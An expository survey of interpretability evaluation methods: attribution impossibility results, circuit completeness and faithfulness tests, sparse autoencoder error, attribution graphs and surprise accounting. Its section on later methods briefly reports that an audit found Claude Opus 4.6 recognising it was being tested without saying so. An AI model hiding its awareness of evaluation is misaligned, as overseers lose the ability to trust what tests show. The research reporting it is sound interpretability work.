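Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. They call a method linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model adds up a separate function of each input.

Three models with a single input show the idea. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

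| Output between 0 and 1/2 | Output above 1/2 | Share of the input | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | Raises the output |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Lowers the output |

Completeness fixes the share at 1 in every case, because each output goes from 0 to 1. Someone who knows only the share cannot tell what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any share and any behaviour near the actual input, some model has both. For any rule that uses only the shares to decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, it follows that

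specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is its probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its actual value, with a baseline that reaches outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of ReLU networks is. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way near the input as everywhere else.

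The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. The methods had to identify whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The researchers checked the answers by running altered copies of each example. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on local behaviour, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small by current standards, so these results are better evidence about tabular models and image classifiers than about language models.

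They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can take a lot of computation. For one question about whether ten pixels affected an output, guaranteeing over 90 percent sensitivity required roughly 20,000 runs.

Other papers drop completeness, one of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects it as too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to all of the method's scores changes nothing it computes, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but that alone isn't evidence that its scores are right.

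*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. This seems the most direct answer to the two-input example, since scoring the pair as well as each input would distinguish the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" there means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that scores add up to a total.

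### Attributions for language models

A sentence in a prompt is either present or absent, so the question of small changes, which the theorem addresses, often doesn't arise, but interactions are still a problem. In the invented figures for the professor example, a professor's suggestion raised B's score by 1.8 relative to A's, and a stranger's raised it by 0.9. Suppose that mentioning a professor who suggests nothing has no effect. The Shapley values are then 1.35 for the suggestion and 0.45 for the professor's standing, which add up to 1.8. But replacing the professor with a stranger would reduce the effect by 0.9, twice the Shapley value for standing.

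With language models, it is also unclear what to divide, because a paragraph of free text has no obvious score, unlike a choice between A and B. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports finding no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The shares also may not add up if the software randomly samples a new reply each time a calculation needs the value of the same prompt, because the intermediate values then no longer cancel. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that whether the Shapley guarantees hold depends on the implementation.

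Cases where either of two causes is enough also occur in practice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attribution methods by removing the source sentences that each had identified as the basis for a statement. The removal had a limited effect for every method, because models can produce plausible text from memory. The sentences may have been enough to produce the statement without being necessary for it.

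Anyone who claims that an attribution is faithful must therefore specify which changes it predicts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated margin, and only if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. In both two-input models, shares of 1/2 fail the first requirement when the intervention is removing one input.

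Tests on language models have had mixed results. *ICE* (2026) compared attributions based on gradients and on attention with random ones. In 18 of 56 English test settings that involved deleting words, the attributions did worse than random, often because gradients gave the most weight to minor words at the start of a sentence. Attributions that agreed better with human judgements were no more faithful. These results show that a plausible set of scores can be wrong, though the tests did not measure completeness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can also mislead, because a method can score better simply when the test leaves more of the prompt in place.

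Attribution scores can still help with narrower tasks, such as screening out irrelevant material. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) divided prompts into meaningful parts and inserted some that had no bearing on the task. Its Shapley-based method consistently gave the inserted parts negligible scores. However, a negligible score does not prove that a part is irrelevant, since x₁ had a share of zero in the earlier example and still mattered.

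Scores that add up are also useful when people want to divide a numerical output among its sources. *Shapley in Context* (2026) recommends Shapley values with a fixed baseline for financial texts, where the model's output is a measure of risk and an analyst wants to see how much of it comes from each source. If the inputs contribute to the output additively, each share is also the effect of returning that input to its baseline value.

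With only a few inputs, researchers can report more than each input's share. Calculating exact Shapley values for a ten-sentence prompt takes 1,024 runs. Those runs are also enough to list every minimal cause of the answer, but averaging them into Shapley values discards that information.

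## Testing whether a circuit is complete

An attribution gives each part a number but doesn't show how the parts work together. A circuit is a more specific proposal about which parts and connections produce a behaviour. Researchers can test it by ablating everything else and running what remains, much as Baetu would test an explanation by simulating it.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example. It studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John going to the store. If the sentence ends with "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Averaged over many such sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time.

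The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach the final scores without passing through other heads. This identified the heads that affect the answer directly. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, including these five:

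| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the attention of later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing |

The first three classes carry out a simple algorithm, which is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. If this is right, repeating both names should confuse the model. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned "John". (They admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.)

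The circuit consists only of 26 attention heads. Every test left the feed-forward blocks running, but the model cannot do the task when all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer are ablated. The heads are therefore not sufficient by themselves.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average lead of the right name. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences about three unrelated people.

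A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads, the difference was 0.46, which means that the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's lead.

A circuit is complete if it also behaves like the model when both are damaged in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit's parts,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K.

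A circuit is minimal if every part matters in some such test. For each part v, there should be a set K of other parts for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large.

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either alone is enough to produce the right answer, like the arsonists' matches. F is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A, and another proposes one that contains both.

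| Circuit | Parts removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but the first is incomplete because the model still works without A. The second is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either part lowers the score from 1 to 0 once the other has been removed, even though removing A alone changes nothing. If an idle third part were added, the circuit would still be complete but no longer minimal, since removing that part would never change the score.

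The real circuit did well on minimality. For each of its heads, the researchers found a set K for which removing the head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the model's lead. They also compared it with a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit was more faithful, since its score differed from the model's by only 0.1. But the completeness tests showed that it was incomplete, because the model did much better than the simpler circuit when the researchers removed the same heads from both.

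### What sampling leaves open

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, so nobody ran the full completeness test. Wang and colleagues instead tested ten random subsets, each whole class of heads, and subsets found by a greedy search, which builds up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave small differences, but those from the greedy search gave differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original lead.

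One bad subset is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, so this circuit failed the researchers' own test. The subsets it failed on contained heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what those subsets had in common. The greedy search found equally large differences for the simpler circuit, so the worst cases did not show that the 26-head circuit was better.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If 1 percent of all subsets gave large differences, ten random draws would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. Random subsets may also be an easy test. They contain half of the circuit on average, and removing 13 heads may damage both the circuit and the model so badly that their scores are similar even if the circuit is incomplete. A greedy search is more likely to find large differences, but it can also miss the largest one.

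Even testing all 67 million subsets would not find every missing cause, because K contains only parts already in the circuit. Suppose the circuit raises the right answer's score by 3, while one part outside it raises the score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. The circuit and the full model both score 3, and removing any set of the circuit's parts lowers both scores by the same amount. The circuit therefore passes the test, even though removing either outside part alone would change the model's score by 2. This could easily happen in language models, where layers often partly reverse what the previous layer added.

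*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) restates completeness in a way that covers this case. A complete circuit must include every part that, if changed, would affect the behaviour under some ablation of the rest of the model. This is close to the general definition of a causally relevant factor, but even harder to test because the ablations range over the whole model.

### A cheaper test, and its blind spot

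Many researchers now use a simpler test of completeness, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. In the example with A and B, removing a circuit that contains only A leaves the model able to do the task, so the test correctly shows that something is missing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show where this test fails. They classify the ways parts combine as AND gates (all parts are needed), OR gates (any one is enough) and ADDER gates (each contributes an amount). Suppose A and B form an AND gate, and the circuit contains only A. Removing A stops the model from working, so the circuit passes even though it omits B. The circuit would fail the faithfulness test, because A cannot do the task alone. In their idealised setting, a circuit that passes both tests must include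 every part of every gate.

The same analysis explains why standard methods of finding circuits miss backups. Most of them use noising, which runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces the values of some parts with those from a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores normal values.

| How A and B combine | Corrupting only A | Restoring only A |
|---|---|---|
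| Both are needed (AND) | Answer lost | No effect |
| Either is enough (OR) | No effect | Answer restored |
| Each adds an amount (ADDER) | Answer weakened | Answer partly restored |

A search that uses noising and removes parts one at a time will discard A from an OR gate, because corrupting it has no effect. B is then the only route left, so the search keeps it, and the circuit contains only one of the two parts. Faster methods that estimate each part's effect from gradients can miss both. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This is a practical improvement, but it could still miss parts that cancel each other out.

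Removing the circuit may also be too easy a test to pass. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, found that the rest of the network performed badly whichever method had found the removed circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. On two sets of exam-style questions, the rest of the network scored about the same as random circuits. Removing almost any large piece of a network may stop it from working, so failure after removal is weak evidence that the piece was the right one.

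### How the ablation changes the score

All these tests depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including the size of the parts, the replacement value and whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of choices. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied the test for the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness, originally 87 percent, moved as follows:

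| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100 percent, and others scored below zero. The version that seemed to match the original hypothesis best, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100 percent.

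The last row of the table concerns how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.5, or 89 percent. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. Neither figure shows that the circuit's lead was too small on the first prompt and too large on the second. The real circuit had this problem too, since its scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

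Researchers also can't correct for these choices by assuming that one method always gives higher scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits that copy a repeated sequence. Switching from a test that kept only the chosen connections to a looser one that kept every connection leading out of a chosen part raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On the indirect-object task, testing at the level of connections had instead produced the higher scores.

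Miller, Chughtai and Saunders conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information. A researcher should therefore use zeros to explain why the model outputs a name at all, and averages to explain why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John". The replacement value acts as a foil, as it did for single heads.

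Evidence for this comes from tiny transformers whose algorithm is known because a program wrote their weights. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Ablating it with values from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while ablating it with zeros breaks the model. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that used values from other prompts, but judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Judged against the circuit for their own type of ablation, all three made no mistakes.

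### Testing what the parts do

Researchers could identify exactly the right heads in a circuit and still be wrong about what those heads compute. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the interpretation as well as the list of parts. The researcher replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the interpretation is correct. If the behaviour changes, the interpretation is wrong or leaves something out.

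Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with similar logic. They believed that certain early heads pass on the position of the repeated name but not the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the correct name's lead hardly changed. When the replacement outputs carried a different position, the lead fell nearly as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads that receive the information.

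In its full form, causal scrubbing follows each path from input to output separately, so a head can have different values on different paths. This isolates influences that ordinary ablation mixes together. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders say the method is often intractable in practice. At each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all. That makes 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, before counting the feed-forward blocks.

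Causal abstraction similarly compares a network with a complete algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding internal mechanisms. They suppose that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. To test this, they run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the activity thought to represent the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the algorithm is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

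For carrying the 1, the best combination of method and layer reached only 65 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 44 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Either the models do something other than carry the 1, or the methods could not find where they do it. But on easy science questions, a variable that stands for the chosen answer reached 99 percent or more in both models. Mueller and colleagues used only examples that the models had answered correctly, so even a perfect score would not explain the models' mistakes.

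### Circuits on benchmarks

The other half of MIB compares methods of finding circuits. It measures faithfulness from 0 (no better than ablating everything) to 1 (the same as the model), for circuits of ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's connections. One score is higher for circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the model. The other, the circuit-model distance, measures how far faithfulness is from 1 on average, so 0 is best. The table shows this distance for random circuits and for the best method overall, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

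| Task and model | Random circuits | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.22 |

These are good results for faithfulness, particularly on the narrower tasks. But a circuit with only one of two interchangeable parts would score as well as a circuit with both, so a low distance is not evidence of completeness. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same method scored 0.71 at picking out the true connections, and the best method scored 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored only 0.28, although it had the lowest distance on GPT-2. So a method that finds faithful circuits in one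 model can evidently pick out the wrong connections in another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. But filtering may remove a backup part that acts only on some prompts, because its effects could look unstable.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the three criteria to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 percent of the model's margin, and one of 189 heads outperformed the whole model. The paper calls the larger circuit complete within the layers it studied. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, however, outperforming the model counts against completeness, because K can be the empty set, so the two scores should match even when nothing is removed. The larger circuit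 probably excludes some heads that work against the right answer, which a full account of the model's behaviour should include.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that many circuits can be equally faithful, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. If so, finding several different circuits for one behaviour would be a sign that each leaves something out.

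*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time. The researchers then read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

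Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The 85 circuits include every faithful circuit, whether or not it was complete, so testing subsets would probably eliminate some of them, but it would not establish what the remaining neurons compute. The 159 mappings are a more serious problem because each scored perfectly on interchange intervention accuracy, a stricter causal test.

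Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring explanation for differences between circuits. They suggest that the search chose arbitrarily among connections that could do the same job. They extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other circuits' words. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

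One recommendation is to keep the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a stable circuit, but it can be the wrong choice for completeness. If half of the runs find A and the other half find its backup B, this rule will drop both, whereas combining the circuits would keep both.

Some differences between circuits are substantial. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from variants of one task shared few connections and sometimes worked poorly on the other variants. According to the paper, a search over mixed examples can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, so it proposes first grouping the examples by how the model processes them. Swapping in equivalent examples can also change a circuit considerably, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops guarantees of stability to address this. A stable circuit could still be incomplete,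 because the search could miss the same backup mechanism every time.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that identifies which of the network's activity represents each of the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Under a few assumptions, the theorem implies that if maps of any kind are allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task.

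Two of these assumptions matter most. The first is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, so the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. The second is that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it, so the map can always select a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

The researchers confirmed this in practice. On the indirect-object task, flexible maps matched a simple algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and achieved high accuracy on small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. However, one algorithm for another task never scored much above 50 percent, even with flexible maps, so a map that exists in theory may be hard to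 find.

Some networks appear to store information nonlinearly, so Sutter and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should always use linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that such explanations still have value. It holds that a network that fits an algorithm through a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up or down.

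By this standard, the flexible maps do badly. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names not seen in training, its accuracy was low. This reply seems right for language models, which constantly receive new inputs. It helps less with the XOR network, whose inputs have only four combinations, leaving little to predict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. That would satisfy an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour, but not someone who wants to know which of two incompatible algorithms produced a particular answer.

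## Measuring what an explanation leaves unexplained

To measure how much of a network's activity they can describe, researchers split the activity into a part they can describe and a remainder. Circuit tests instead show whether some of the network's parts can do what the whole network does.

### The error of a sparse autoencoder

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary never quite add up to the activations x that they are meant to rebuild. The difference is the error:

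x = (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + error

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is its strength. The usual measure of the remainder is

unexplained share = average of |error|² / average of |x − mean of x|²

so a value of 0.2 means that the features account for 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) point out in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. "Dark matter" is their name for the variation that the features miss.

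This error might be safe to ignore if it were random noise, so Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could predict it from the activations. They fitted the formula on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and checked it on the rest. Across autoencoders for three language models, the formula predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error. It predicted 15 to 72 percent of the error itself, which has a direction as well as a size. Much of the error therefore has structure that the autoencoder consistently fails to represent.

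The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part did worse and produced features harder to interpret. Yet the unpredictable part damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it wasn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues could reduce it somewhat by using the output of autoencoders at earlier layers, which suggests that some of it comes from the method rather than the network.

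### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, but not how that activity leads to an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, addressed this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt and how they influence one another.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks from that layer onwards. Swapping the transcoder in for the real blocks gives a "replacement model". For a model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (The researchers used only prompts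 that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out easy cases.)

To explain a single prompt, they then added back the exact difference between each real block's output and the transcoder's. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, at their values in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Error nodes influence later nodes, but nothing in the graph explains the error nodes' own values.

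Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. The researchers treat every influence as positive and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, and I is the identity matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

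Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 75 percent of its input from a token and 25 percent from another error node. Then

replacement = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78

The weights in the completeness score are 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt:

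| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Each feature of a per-layer transcoder contributes to only one layer, so its graphs tend to have longer chains. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. The longer chains could account for most of the difference in replacement scores. If features supply 80 percent of the input at every step, the replacement score is 0.64 for a chain of two steps and 0.33 for a chain of five, while the completeness score is 0.80 for both.

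A graph can therefore score higher because it has fewer steps, even if the network takes more. For a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another through several layers. The cross-layer graph merged these steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also reinforces these features through several layers, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

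Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers also remove the least influential nodes and count them as part of the error. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, this had the following effect:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

### Causes that the scores miss

Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they can leave out the most important step without any error node to mark the gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer B to a feature active just after "(b)" in the prompt. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that information affected the answer through attention. A graph like this could have a completeness score of 1 and still not explain the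 choice.

Attention was also crucial in an experiment that resembles the professor example. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

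The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as Mill's absent sentinel. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invented a fact about somebody may require explaining why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph shows only active features.

Interventions on the original model partly supported the graphs. When the researchers ablated one feature, the graph's predictions of how strongly other features would respond had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. The corrected model predicted changes one layer after an intervention fairly well, but its errors grew over later layers. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure depends on the researchers' judgement and choice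 of prompts, but it covers failures that the two scores can't detect.

### Later methods

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations measures what the description failed to convey. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate, because the training rewards only the reconstruction and not the truth of each sentence, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

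*Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a different tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using at its intermediate layers. It can reveal a step in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't divide the model's activity into parts that add up to the whole. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a subset of a chosen size can approximate a model's full output. Varying the size shows how much more accurate the approximation becomes as the subset grows.

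Another approach avoids reconstruction error by studying the network's own neurons. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He splits each neuron into two halves, its positive activity and its negative activity, and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

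Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. A LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports a related finding from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, averaged over many texts. If these results hold up, researchers may not need dictionaries to find suitable units, but they would still have to show how the neurons combine to produce a particular answer.

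### Surprise accounting

All these measures give a share of something, such as variance or influence, and most of them improve as an explanation gets longer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed a measure that also charges for length. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

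Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs and feed into a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

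| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus a pattern in how the NOT gates of the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the fact that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so the 256 results are much less surprising once we know that the final gate is an OR. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and removes about 15 bits of surprise, so it gains almost nothing on its own. But combined with the last pattern, which takes only 7 bits to state, it implies that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

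This measure solves a problem with Bradley's account, in which adding that it was raining in Peru made an explanation more informative. Under this measure, mentioning the rain would add bits to the explanation without removing any surprise. The measure also allows for behaviour that has no short explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, such as which toys are often red, a table of those facts may have the lowest total.

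The totals depend on what else we think could have happened. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit only if the gate had to be either AND or OR, and both were equally likely. There is no agreed way to choose these possibilities for a language model. In 2024, ARC was still designing algorithms to find explanations of this kind for neural networks.

### Compact proofs

A proof leaves no surprise about what it proves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used this to test explanations. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then used what they knew about the networks to prove a minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the general method as writing a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The method can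 test an explanation regardless of how it was found.

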